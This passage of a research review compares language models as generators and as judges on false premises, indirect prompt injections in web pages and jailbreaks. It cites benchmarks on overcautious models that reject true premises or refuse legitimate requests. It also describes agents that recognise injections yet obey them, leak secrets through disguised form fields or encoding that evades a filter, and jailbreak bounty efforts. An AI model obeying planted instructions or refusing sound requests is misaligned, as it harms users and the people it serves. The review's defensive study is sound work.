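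To answer a question about news, a model also has to find the relevant facts before it can notice that they conflict with the question. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with live web search on BBC stories from February 2026. Four leading chatbots answered 88% to 96% of ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers then gave each chatbot 100 questions that each contained one false detail. One asked about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and a tempting option repeated the BBC's description of the nine people who had died. For every question, the chatbots could also choose the answer that there was not enough information.

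| Chatbot | Flagged the false premise | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Suzgun and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro accepted 20% of the false premises and GPT-5 accepted 64%. They counted a premise as accepted if the chatbot did not flag it, but a chatbot can leave a premise unflagged without being misled by it. Grok 4 must have chosen the correct option at least 11 times without challenging the question, and Claude must have flagged at least 32 premises and still chosen a wrong option. A flag counted even if it appeared only in the model's reasoning, so a user who saw only the chosen option might never learn of the objection.

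### Premises that fill a gap

Models are better at noticing missing information than at questioning invented information that fills the gap. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) shows this with school arithmetic problems. One problem implies that Jones has 14 of some item but gives no price. Madiraju added "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars. The model replied that the total could not be determined because the problem contained no financial information. When the added words were "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the same model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 without comment.

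Madiraju ran this comparison on four open models, the largest with 26 billion parameters, using 150 problems in each condition. When the added details concerned a person in the problem but were no use for the calculation, the models identified the question as unanswerable in 67% to 91% of cases. With a usable invented number, this fell to 47% to 79%. The share of responses that gave an answer rose from 19–47% to 40–75%, including some that also called the question unanswerable. A usable premise therefore makes models considerably less likely to flag the problem, but not every response is like the $42 example, which gave an answer without flagging anything.

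It is also debatable whether $42 is a mistake. The problem doesn't support the invented price, but it doesn't contradict it either, and a user is normally free to say "suppose they cost $3". Madiraju accepts this and notes that the main experiment never told the models to reject such additions. Accepting an added number is riskier when it comes from a web page or another AI system, because neither has the authority to change the problem.

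A further test on the smallest model, Gemma 4 E2B, gives clearer evidence of a failure. Madiraju either deleted one intermediate value from a worked solution or replaced it with a wrong one. In both cases, the model could have recalculated the value from the problem. It reached the right answer 98% of the time when a value late in the solution was missing, but only 35% of the time when the value was wrong. Across all positions, it flagged about a third of the wrong values.

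### Judges with a different question to answer

If acting as a judge were enough to make a model suspicious of premises, it should help even when nobody mentions the premises. Madiraju gave the same four models worked solutions and asked them to judge whether each answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some contained an invented supporting fact, and some lacked a required step.

As a judge, the largest model rejected 29% of the solutions with an invented fact, 5% of those with a missing step and 2% of the intact ones. The three smaller models rejected at most 21% of the solutions with an invented fact. As generators, all four had objected to usable invented premises far more often. The two tests used different material, so they are not a matched comparison. Accepting the flawed solutions was also not always wrong, because an answer can follow from an invented fact and readers can often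 fill in a missing step. Still, acting as judges did not lead the models to examine premises when they were asked about something else.

Models have a similar weakness when choosing between proofs. Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models each write four responses to every false theorem and pick the best of their own responses in a knockout tournament. This lowered the rate of false proofs from 56% to 50% for the smaller model and from 65% to 57% for the larger one. Both rates were still well above what the models would have reached by picking an honest response whenever they had written one. The models often preferred a confident proof of a false statement to a response that pointed out the error.

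The smaller model did better when it repeatedly checked and revised a single solution, which brought its rate down to 43%. For the larger model, revision helped about as much as the tournament did. Models may also be biased towards their own errors when they review their work, a problem that matters more for monitoring.

Judges in the same study did very well when they were given the original problem. To score the responses, Petrov and colleagues gave a judge that problem, the false version and the response, and asked whether the response had accepted the false version, noticed the flaw or restored the true theorem. The smaller Qwen model agreed with human labels 91% of the time as a judge, although it had accepted 56% of the false theorems as a generator. But the original problem reveals the flaw, so a generator that was given it would probably also have objected much more often.

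### Telling the generator to check

A more direct test of whether the role matters is to keep the model as a generator and change its instructions. Chen, Gao and colleagues told the models that they could reject the drug request. GPT-4 then refused 32 of 50 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, though neither had refused any before. The Llama models refused about as often as before. When the prompt also told the models to recall how the brand and generic names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests and explained that the two names referred to the same drug. Llama 3 70B refused 46 and GPT-4o mini refused 31.

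Llama 3 8B, by contrast, began to refuse most requests, but in 33 of the 50 cases it gave no correct reason. Such a refusal protects the reader from this letter but gives little reason to think the model has understood the problem. Chen, Gao and colleagues also point out that writing the reminder about names requires knowing in advance which fact the user has got wrong. A developer therefore could not write a reminder for every possible mistake.

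Petrov and colleagues used a more general instruction, telling models to make sure a problem was correct before trying to solve it. DeepSeek V3.1 improved the most. Its rate of false proofs fell by 34 points to about 36%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate without the instruction. Most of the gains came from responses that replaced the false theorem with the true one, without saying so, and proved that instead. These responses avoid endorsing a falsehood, but the user may never learn that the original statement was wrong.

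Asking a model to check a question before responding can also make it less accurate. Madiraju told Gemma 4 E2B to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one small model, so it is weak evidence about stronger models.

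### The cost in false alarms

These gains all came on requests that deserved an objection. A check's value also depends on how it affects sound requests, which are much more common. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* by giving models individual premises and asking whether each was true. Some premises came from questions about cancer. Others came from pairs of general questions that the dataset's creators built by swapping names in database facts. Some tests also gave the model reference material or let it search the web.

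| Model and type of premise | False premises rejected | True premises wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, general facts, web search | 94% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, general facts, no sources | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, cancer, web search | 96% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B, general facts, no sources | 96% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general facts, no sources | 92% | 74% |

The models caught nearly every false premise, but the smaller ones did so largely because they rejected almost everything. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject claims they cannot verify, not just claims they have reason to doubt. Letting Gemini reason first did not solve this, and with four passages of reference material it raised wrongful rejections of true general facts from 32% to 47%.

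These results cast doubt on the high recognition rates in the snowballing experiment, which had no true claims as a control. A judge like Llama 3 8B would label almost all of a generator's false claims as false, but it would also label most of the true ones as false. Models seem to have the opposite bias when they have to object without being asked. In *RPCBench*, they missed about half of the flawed requests but objected to hardly any sound ones. The tests differ, but the contrast suggests that a direct question makes models more willing to say "false" and also helps them know what to look for.

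Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false premises in about 13% of them. At that rate, 130 of every 1,000 questions would have a false premise. If each question rested on one premise and Gemini performed as it did on general facts with web search, it would catch about 122 of those 130 and wrongly challenge about 206 of the other 870, so more than six in ten of its objections would be mistaken. When Wang and colleagues weighted the quality of full answers by the same 13%, answering the question directly scored better than every method that looked for false premises first. Checking first could be more useful in fields such as medicine, where users may be wrong more often.

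Training a model to object can also make it refuse legitimate requests. Chen, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of drug requests paired with good refusals. On new requests about cancer drugs, refusals rose from 12 to 100 out of 100 for GPT-4o mini and from 30 to 99 for Llama. Of 20 legitimate requests, such as messages based on real drug recalls, the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. The researchers consider this a reasonable balance because the models explained their refusals, but a tool that turns away a quarter or more of valid requests would frustrate many users. Twenty requests are too few to estimate that rate precisely.

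### How much the question explains

A more precise question can improve a judge's performance without adding false alarms, at least up to a point. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took explanations that AI models had written for moral judgments about pictured scenes, and altered some of them by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. A model then judged the explanations under three prompts. The general prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, the second defined the three kinds of error, and the third told the judge to look specifically for missing premises.

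| Prompt | Intact explanations wrongly flagged | Missing steps found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| With definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Looking for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the errors for the judge raised its detection of missing steps by 48 points without raising false alarms, so it became better at telling complete explanations from incomplete ones. Telling it to look specifically for missing premises raised detection by another 11 points, but also raised false alarms by 30 points and made the judge worse at finding the other errors. The gap between the percentage of missing steps found and the percentage of intact explanations flagged was 11 points with the general prompt, 59 with the definitions and 40 with the narrow instruction.

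The test may have slightly favored the definitions, because the researchers had used a model judge with the same categories to check that each altered explanation contained the intended error. The definitions also helped less with invented details, which are closer to false premises, than with missing steps. With the general prompt, the judge already caught 82% of invented details, so a judge can find many false claims when it is only told to look for errors of any kind.

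None of these experiments varies the role and the request to check independently, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributes to the judge's advantage. But the request accounts for the largest changes. It raised GPT-4's refusals of the drug requests from none to 94% while the model was still a generator. In *BrokenMath*, it cut DeepSeek's false proofs by 34 points, whereas letting the Qwen models judge between their own responses cut theirs by only 5 and 9. This comparison is rough because DeepSeek is a different model and had the most room to improve. A fresh session seems to give a further benefit after a model has committed to a wrong answer, as GPT-4's 55 out of 58 suggests, but that figure also lacks a control with true claims.

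The judge's advantage therefore depends on whoever writes the prompt. Park and colleagues call this problem circular, because the errors that most need catching are the ones an operator has not anticipated. A developer who suspects that users confuse drug names can ask any model to check for that, whether it is answering or judging. For a mistake nobody has thought of, the developer can only ask a general question, and when Park and colleagues asked the judge one, it failed to notice more than two thirds of the missing steps.

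## Hidden instructions in web pages: detecting them and obeying them

A prompt injection tries to change what a model does, unlike a false premise, which misleads it about the facts. An indirect injection reaches an AI agent through a web page, email or document rather than from the user, and may make it leak private data, promote a product or abandon the user's task. These attacks work because a language model receives the user's request and the outside material as one sequence of text, and nothing in its design reliably separates instructions from other text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) lists attacks demonstrated on real products. In one, a single email from an attacker made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking on anything.

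The strongest models detect nearly all hidden instructions when asked to look for them, but some of these models obey the same instructions when working as agents. Judges have a clearer advantage here than with any other manipulation considered so far. However, agents usually aren't told what to look for, as detectors are, and a suitable warning makes many agents much more resistant.

### The same pages in two roles

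Chen and colleagues built *BrowseSafe++* mostly from injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept each injection unchanged, rewrote the page around it to protect privacy, and made a copy of the page without the injection. The benchmark contains 38,675 of these pairs, including 9,175 for testing.

Fifteen models took both a detection test and an agent test. In the detection test, a model received a single page with no user task and had to decide whether the page was safe. Its prompt defined prompt injection and described where attacks are often hidden. In the agent test, the model received the attacked page as the result of a browsing step, together with a user's request and simulated tools for opening links, sending emails, submitting forms and saving notes. The prompt included an instruction to finish the whole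 job without pausing for confirmation, but no warning about instructions in pages. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the agent had followed the injection.

Chen and colleagues compared the roles using a version of each page in Markdown, a simple text format that keeps headings and links. The fifteen models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 74.15% of these cases, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in the detection test.

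| | Followed the injection | Did not follow the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the page | 8,182 cases: recognised but obeyed | Recognised and resisted |
| Missed the attack | 2,853 cases: neither recognised nor resisted | Not recognised, but not obeyed either |

The last cell contains attacks that a model missed but did not follow. These count as successes in the agent test even though the model showed no sign of recognising the attack. It may have been occupied with the user's task, or not capable enough to carry out the injected instruction. Llama 3.1 8B's detection scores imply that it flagged only about 16% of attacked pages. It missed and followed the injection on 18.95% of pages, so it must have missed but not followed it on roughly 65%. It therefore resisted far more injections as an agent than it recognised as a judge, the reverse of the usual pattern. This kind of resistance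 offers little reassurance, because a different wording or a more capable model could remove it.

The leading models missed far fewer attacks. The next table shows the results for seven of them. The share of attacked pages flagged is calculated from each model's accuracy and F1 scores. The last column is a share of the attacked pages on which both tests gave a valid result.

| Model | Attacked pages flagged | Clean pages flagged | Flagged and followed |
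|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 21% | 19.74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 4% | 15.83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (pages it answered) | 89% | 8% | 12.66% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 93% | 15% | 6.12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 19% | 2.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 1.97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 15% | 1.59% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 detect injections almost equally well, but Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the same injection ten times as often as GPT-5.5. A model's skill at detecting injections is therefore a poor predictor of how well it resists them as an agent.

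### Why the 74% figure is hard to interpret

False alarms inflate the pooled figure. A model that flagged every page would also have flagged every injection it followed, and each of those cases would look as if the model had recognized the injection but obeyed it anyway. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest F1 score of the prompted models, still flagged 13.82% to 15.10% of clean pages, depending on page format. Weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, did much worse. Mistral NeMo flagged 52% of clean Markdown pages and about 68% of attacked ones, so most of its flags had little to do with the injection. A stricter count would include only pairs in which the model flagged the attacked page and did not flag the clean copy.

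However, false alarms can't explain the whole result. Opus 5.5 flagged about 4% of clean pages, but it both flagged and followed the injection on nearly 16% of attacked pages. Even if it raised false alarms on 4% of attacked pages and obeyed the injection on all of them, that would leave about 12% of attacked pages unexplained.

The pooled figure also depends heavily on which models are included, because models that follow more injections contribute more cases. Sonnet 5 may have supplied as many as 1,800 of the 8,182 flagged cases, and Llama 3.1 8B as many as 1,700 of the 2,853 missed ones. Without Llama, the pooled figure would be well above 74%.

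The way Chen and colleagues selected pages also favors the detectors. They started with pages that an AI classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged. Three models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an injection, and only pages with at least four yes votes out of six were kept. This is a sensible way to remove pages flagged by mistake, but it also removes injections that models tend to miss. One of the three voting models, GPT-5.5, was later tested as a detector.

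Detection also varied with the page format, even though every version contained the full injection. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught at most 73.70% of attacks in any single one of three text formats, but it caught 87.68% in at least one of the three. A judge therefore misses some attacks because of how the page is presented, even though it can recognise them in another format.

Results for a single model are more useful to a developer than the pooled figure. Sonnet 5 missed only about 2% of attacked pages, so it must have flagged at least nine in ten of the injections it followed. A second copy of the model, screening pages first, could have stopped most of those injections. But it would also have blocked about a fifth of clean pages. Since few real pages contain injections, most of the pages it blocked would be harmless.

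### Why attack rates differ between the two agent tests

In a second agent test, Chen and colleagues ran seven models on 1,024 tasks in a simulated workspace. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. Sonnet 5's rate was 2.05%, compared with at least 19.74% in the first test.

The main reason is that the tests use different definitions of success. The first counted any movement towards the injected instruction as following it, even if the agent did the user's job correctly and only adopted a tone specified only in the injection, or tried to open a link. In the second, an attack succeeded only if the attacker's whole goal was met, as shown by the agent's final answer, changes in the workspace, or both. So in many of the cases where models obeyed an attack they could recognise, they may have obeyed only partly or in fairly minor ways.

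The agents' instructions also differed. The first prompt pressed the agent to work out and carry out every step, while the second told it to treat page content as external information. These differences did not affect every model equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar rates in both tests. It both flagged and followed the injection on 2.90% of pages in the first, and the attacker fully succeeded against it on 2.93% of tasks in the second.

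Low success rates for fixed injections are also weak evidence that a model is safe. When attackers could revise the injection after each failure, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and on 65% to 95% against the other six models.

### Telling the agent what to look for

Unlike the agents, the detectors in *BrowseSafe++* had no task to carry out and had a description of the attack. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tried to separate these two advantages. They gave an agent a made-up secret, a tool for sending data and a policy that allowed sending the secret only to one trusted address. The user asked for a summary of a web page, and the attacker controlled only that page.

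GPT-4o resisted all ten kinds of openly worded injection. But when the page presented the same leak as a routine technical step, such as filling in a required field, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40.0% of trials and GPT-4o mini in 62.5%. As a detector, GPT-4o mini was asked whether the page contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret, and it flagged all 80 disguised attacks and none of the clean pages.

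Rahman and Kim then kept GPT-4o in the role of agent and changed only its policy:

| GPT-4o's policy as an agent | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No confidentiality policy | 38.1% |
| Ordinary confidentiality policy | 31.9% |
| Forbidden behaviors named, with a clause covering the secret "in any form" | 0% |
| Forbidden behaviors named, without that clause | 48.8% |

The ordinary policy made little difference, which suggests that GPT-4o treated the disguised page's instruction as part of its task, rather than being persuaded to drop a rule it was trying to apply. With the broad clause, it resisted in all 120 trials without changing roles, so an agent can be able to resist and still fail because it lacks a suitable instruction. Naming the behaviors was not enough by itself, whereas in *Critical or Compliant?*, defining errors was enough to greatly improve a judge's detection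 of missing steps.

It isn't clear that the narrower policy made GPT-4o worse than the ordinary one. Two runs with identical settings produced 51 leaks in 160 trials (31.9%) and 64 in 160 (40.0%). The difference is 13 trials, or about 8 percentage points, not the roughly 13 points that Rahman and Kim report. The wording of an attack mattered even more. Five paraphrases of one disguise had success rates from 0% to 100%, so the averages reflect the wordings chosen rather than a stable property of the model.

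The comparison between roles is also incomplete. The detector was GPT-4o mini and the policy test used GPT-4o, so no single model appears in both roles with both kinds of instruction. Rahman and Kim describe the detector's perfect score as an upper bound, because its prompt closely matched the attacks. They could not test whether the broad clause would stop tricks it did not name, because the new tricks they wrote failed even under the ordinary policy.

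In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tested warnings, on a broader set of agent tasks. They took eight of the hardest combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. They either added a warning about injections to the agent's general instructions or attached a reminder to every tool result.

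| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no warning | With a general warning | With a reminder on each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2% | 38.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 44.0% | 26.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 43.2% | 31.2% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 34.6% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A general warning removed most or all of the problem for the two largest models, without hurting performance on tasks that had no attacks. Smaller models needed a reminder next to the untrusted text, and even with one, Qwen3 8B obeyed nearly one attack in five. Neither helped the smallest model, Qwen3.5 2B. Warnings are therefore an easy first step for developers of capable agents, but developers can't rely on them for every model.

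A judge depends on its instructions too. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters that were also given the user's request. They caught 54% to 78% of injections in tool results at a false-positive rate of 1%, fewer than the best specialised detectors caught. One of them, a Qwen model, caught 69% and 61% of two kinds of code attack but only 1% of injections related to the user's task. The question in its prompt was about actions, and the prompt included an instruction not to flag ordinary requests between people. The study used only this prompt, so its wording may partly explain why the judge missed so many task-related injections.

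### Noticing an attack without resisting it

If a warning helps, it may be because agents do not otherwise consider whether they are being manipulated. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Models ranked options such as rental listings after reading text that promoted an invented concept. They could recognise the concept as fake when asked directly, but most almost never mentioned manipulation in the reasoning behind their rankings. Only Claude Opus 4.8 did so consistently, and it flagged the text in just 10% to 32% of cases when the text followed the listings in the user's message, and in 6% to 10% when it arrived as a search result. The lower rate for search results is worrying because web agents get most of their untrusted text from tools.

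In other cases, an agent notices the danger and carries on. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps at which Qwen3 8B had just read an injection and its internal state showed signs of having done so. Gupta and Tembey (2026) report in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the model explicitly recognised the risk in 47.0% of these steps but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it did not discuss the risk. Asking a model to consider whether a page is hostile would help with the second kind of failure, but not necessarily with the first. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found a similar pattern for risky actions in general. Agents knew nearly all of the risks in the abstract, missed more of them in concrete scenarios, and failed most often when they had to act.

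Several studies look for the origin of this gap inside the model using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models a fixed role, such as a company's customer service assistant, and tested whether 300 messages, some of them attacks and the rest ordinary questions, could make the models abandon it. Probes could tell attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first.

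To find which layers determine whether the model obeys, Wen and colleagues took runs in which it had obeyed and replaced its internal state at the end of the prompt with the average state from runs in which it had resisted. In Qwen3 4B, which has 36 layers, this had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 90% of cases. They also tested prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted, so the text was the same for both outcomes. The replacement raised the chance of resisting from 57% to 93%, while with a state from runs in which the model had obeyed, the chance was 54%. In all five models, the layer where the replacement had the most effect was between 63% and 91% of the way through the model. Information about the attack was therefore present long before it had much effect on what the model did.

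A detector trained on the model's first layer caught only 13.3% of attacks when some letters were replaced with similar-looking digits, while one trained on layer 24 still caught all of them. The early signal seems to depend largely on the spelling of suspicious words, so it doesn't show that the model understands the attack from the first layer.

Most of the study's attacks also came directly from the user rather than from web pages. When instructions were hidden in retrieved documents, the replacement made the model resist in 43.3% of cases, but random numbers of the same size worked just as well. In a smaller trial, using the internal contrast from direct attacks made the model resist in 95.5% of cases. In longer agent tasks, changing the state at a single point did not control the outcome. The late stage may still matter for hidden instructions, but the evidence is much weaker than for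 direct attacks.

Dong and colleagues studied agents that had read injections in tool results. In eight open models, including the very large Kimi K3, probes distinguished steps just after an injection from other steps with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 (0.5 is chance). This looks like strong evidence that agents detect attacks they then obey.

Kale and Vishwanath showed that a test of this kind can be misleading. Injections arrived at predictable points and made tool results longer, so a classifier that used only position in the conversation and text length, without looking inside the model, scored 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of clean copies of the same conversations. Like Claude Haiku 4.5 in *BrowseSafe++*, the probes flagged most attacks but also most harmless material.

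When Kale and Vishwanath added clean copies and harmless look-alikes to the training data, the median false-alarm rate on clean copies fell from 80% to 17%. The AUROC for telling an attack from its clean copy rose from 0.87 to 0.98 in applications the probe had been trained on, and was 0.92 in new ones. With a threshold based on normal traffic, the retrained probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications, and 82% in new ones. So the models' internal states contain information about many of the injections they obey, although that information is less clear than the original scores suggested.

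Whenever their probe detected an injection, Dong and colleagues inserted a short passage about resisting injections at the start of the agent's reasoning. This lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3 8B from 47.2% to 2.9%, compared with 18.2% for reminders. Inserting the passage at every step worked about as well against attacks, but the agent then completed 54.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 69.1% when they inserted it only after a detection. The model could apparently already resist injections, but needed a prompt at the right moment to do so.

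Detecting that an injection is present is also different from detecting that it is taking effect. Gupta and Tembey compared five internal detectors on successful and failed attacks. PIShield, which is trained to recognise the presence of an injection, had an AUROC of 0.898 for failed attacks on a Qwen model but only 0.637 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's request, scored 0.691 for failed attacks and 0.949 for successful ones. One possible reason is that blatant attacks are easy both to recognise and to refuse. If so, a detector of blatant attacks would do worst on the attacks that succeed, an example of correlated failure. Gupta and Tembey caution that differences in wording, length and type of attack could also explain the pattern.

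*BrowseSafe++* shows little sign of such a correlation. The fifteen models flagged an average of about 78% of all attacked Markdown pages, close to the 74% they flagged among pages whose injections they followed. The comparison is rough because the 74% gives more weight to models that followed many injections.

### Screening pages and limiting what agents can do

A small model trained for the task can judge whether a web page contains an attack. Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a text detector with 0.8 billion parameters, on pairs of attacked and clean pages. They trained it to label each page and to score an attacked page higher than its clean copy, which discouraged it from relying on the page's topic or layout. On HTML pages, it reached an F1 score of 98.29 and flagged 1.35% of clean pages, while GPT-6 Astra scored 91.55 and flagged 14.32%. On Markdown, its lead was smaller,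 at 93.26 against 91.30, and it flagged 7.40% of clean pages. Screening 1,000 pages cost about $0.18, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models.

These results favor BrowseSafe-Guard somewhat, because its training and test pages came from the same collection. When Chen and colleagues used it to screen pages for an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it blocked 94.53% of pages with the original injections. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%. As with any judge that reads the page, an attacker can write text intended to fool the detector as well as the agent.

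Rahman and Kim found that the two defences that held best worked without inspecting the content. One was a list of approved destinations, which lets the software block data sent to any other address without checking whether the message looks suspicious. The other isolated capabilities by splitting the agent in two. One part reads the page but has no access to the secret or the tools, while the other holds the secret and chooses the actions but never sees the page. An injection can distort the first part's summary, but that part has no secret to reveal.

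Neither defence stopped the disguised attacks. On the same Llama 3.1 8B agent, they succeeded 21.2% of the time with no defence, 38.8% when the page arrived in a separate input channel, and 32.5% with SecAlign, a version of the model trained to ignore injected instructions. Each figure comes from a single run, so their order means little, but all three are far from zero. SecAlign did stop the simpler injections it was designed for. Rahman and Kim also built a filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret. It worked until the agent encoded the secret in a way the filter had not been written to decode.

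They caution against reading too much into the two zeros. A list of approved destinations stops these leaks by definition, because the experiment counts a leak only when the secret goes somewhere unapproved. It also blocks legitimate messages to new addresses, so it suits an agent that deals with a few known services better than one that must write to anyone. The split agent produced a good summary in nine of ten clean runs, but summarising is an easy case, because the plan doesn't depend on what the page contains. Splitting would reduce performance more for an agent that has to choose its next step from what it reads. The experiments also covered only one action at a time, so they don't show what happens when an agent tries again after a blocked action or spreads a secret over several messages.

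Defences of this kind also don't depend on which model the developer uses. In *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), a study of agents that serve several customers through shared tools, Claude refused all 26 blatant injections and current versions of GPT-5.6 refused all 30. Given the same text, earlier GPT models complied in 18 of 36 cases and Gemini models in 27 of 36. A developer who switched models could therefore face a very different risk without changing any code.

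The same study tested a request that looked like ordinary business. Some models declined it, but the tools carried it out in all 26 cases where a model attempted it. A judge has little evidence for flagging such a request, because a legitimate user could have sent the same words. The tools therefore have to check whether the requester has permission.

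## Harmful requests: complying with them and recognising them

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as for help making weapons, and some users look for prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around this training. A model that has complied with a jailbreak can often recognise its own reply as harmful when shown it in a new session. This was the strongest early evidence that models are harder to manipulate as judges than as generators. Judges trained for the task have since held up well against determined human attackers. However, safety judges do much worse on borderline replies, and their mistakes distort estimates of how often generators fail.

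### Showing a model its own harmful reply

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They then put each reply into a new prompt and asked a model whether the text was harmful. Each model judged its own replies and the other model's.

| Judge | Author of the replies | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged when the question came before the text |
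|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 9% | 42% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 38% | 80% |

As a judge, each model caught 49 of the 50 harmful replies it had written. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms. Llama 2 was much worse at telling harmful text from harmless text, especially when it read the question first, and it flagged advice on opening a spreadsheet as harmful.

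A judge should do well here because it reads only the reply, not the request that persuaded the generator to comply. The judge also starts in a fresh context, while a generator that has begun to agree tends to keep agreeing, according to an argument that Phute and colleagues cite.

But the first of these reasons also means that the experiment was not a matched comparison. The judge never saw the manipulation, so the judge's success shows that a developer can keep manipulation away from a judge, not that the judge would have resisted it. Phute and colleagues also hand-picked explicitly harmful replies from Llama 2, which left out borderline ones. A single miss in 50 harmful replies is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because both models are long out of date and nobody was trying to fool the judge.

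### Judging the request instead

*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave the second instance the request itself. The second instance looked for a harmful passage or intention while the first prepared an answer, and the system withheld the answer if the second found either. Both instances read the same deceptive text, so this is much closer to a matched comparison. An attack succeeded only if the generator complied and the judge missed the harm.

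With GPT-3.5 as both generator and judge, the judge eliminated an average of 66% of successful attacks, ranging from 9% to 97% depending on the type of attack. This left an average success rate of 23.6%. GPT-4 eliminated 88% on average, which left 5.0%. On 805 ordinary prompts, the judge barely changed how many GPT-3.5 answered and reduced GPT-4's share by 2.77%. Models can therefore often recognise harmful requests that they would have complied with, but GPT-3.5 as judge let through about a third of the attacks that had succeeded against the generator. GPT-3.5's near-perfect score on its own replies came from different, easier material.

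The two designs have different weaknesses:

| | Judging the reply | Judging the request |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the manipulation | Little, unless the reply repeats it | Full |
| Delay | The judge has to wait for some or all of the reply | None for over 95% of ordinary prompts in three of four set-ups |
| What it is likely to miss | Replies that look harmless without the request | Requests that hide their purpose well |

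A small model can be a good judge of requests. Wang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on GPT-4's assessments of nearly 39,000 prompts. The resulting model protected other models about as well as GPT-4 did, and beat seven other defences in 55 of 60 combinations of attack and target.

### Classifiers trained to resist attack

Anthropic, which makes Claude, went further and trained separate judges for requests and replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model generate training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The judge for replies reads each reply as the generator writes it and can stop it partway through.

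Outsiders were offered up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, a single approach that works on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. About 183 people took part actively, for an estimated total of 3,000 hours or more. None of them reported a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it resisted attacks partly because it blocked requests almost indiscriminately.

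A later version was practical to deploy. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human attackers tested only the prototype, so the results for one version do not carry over to the other. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty on its first-generation classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak.

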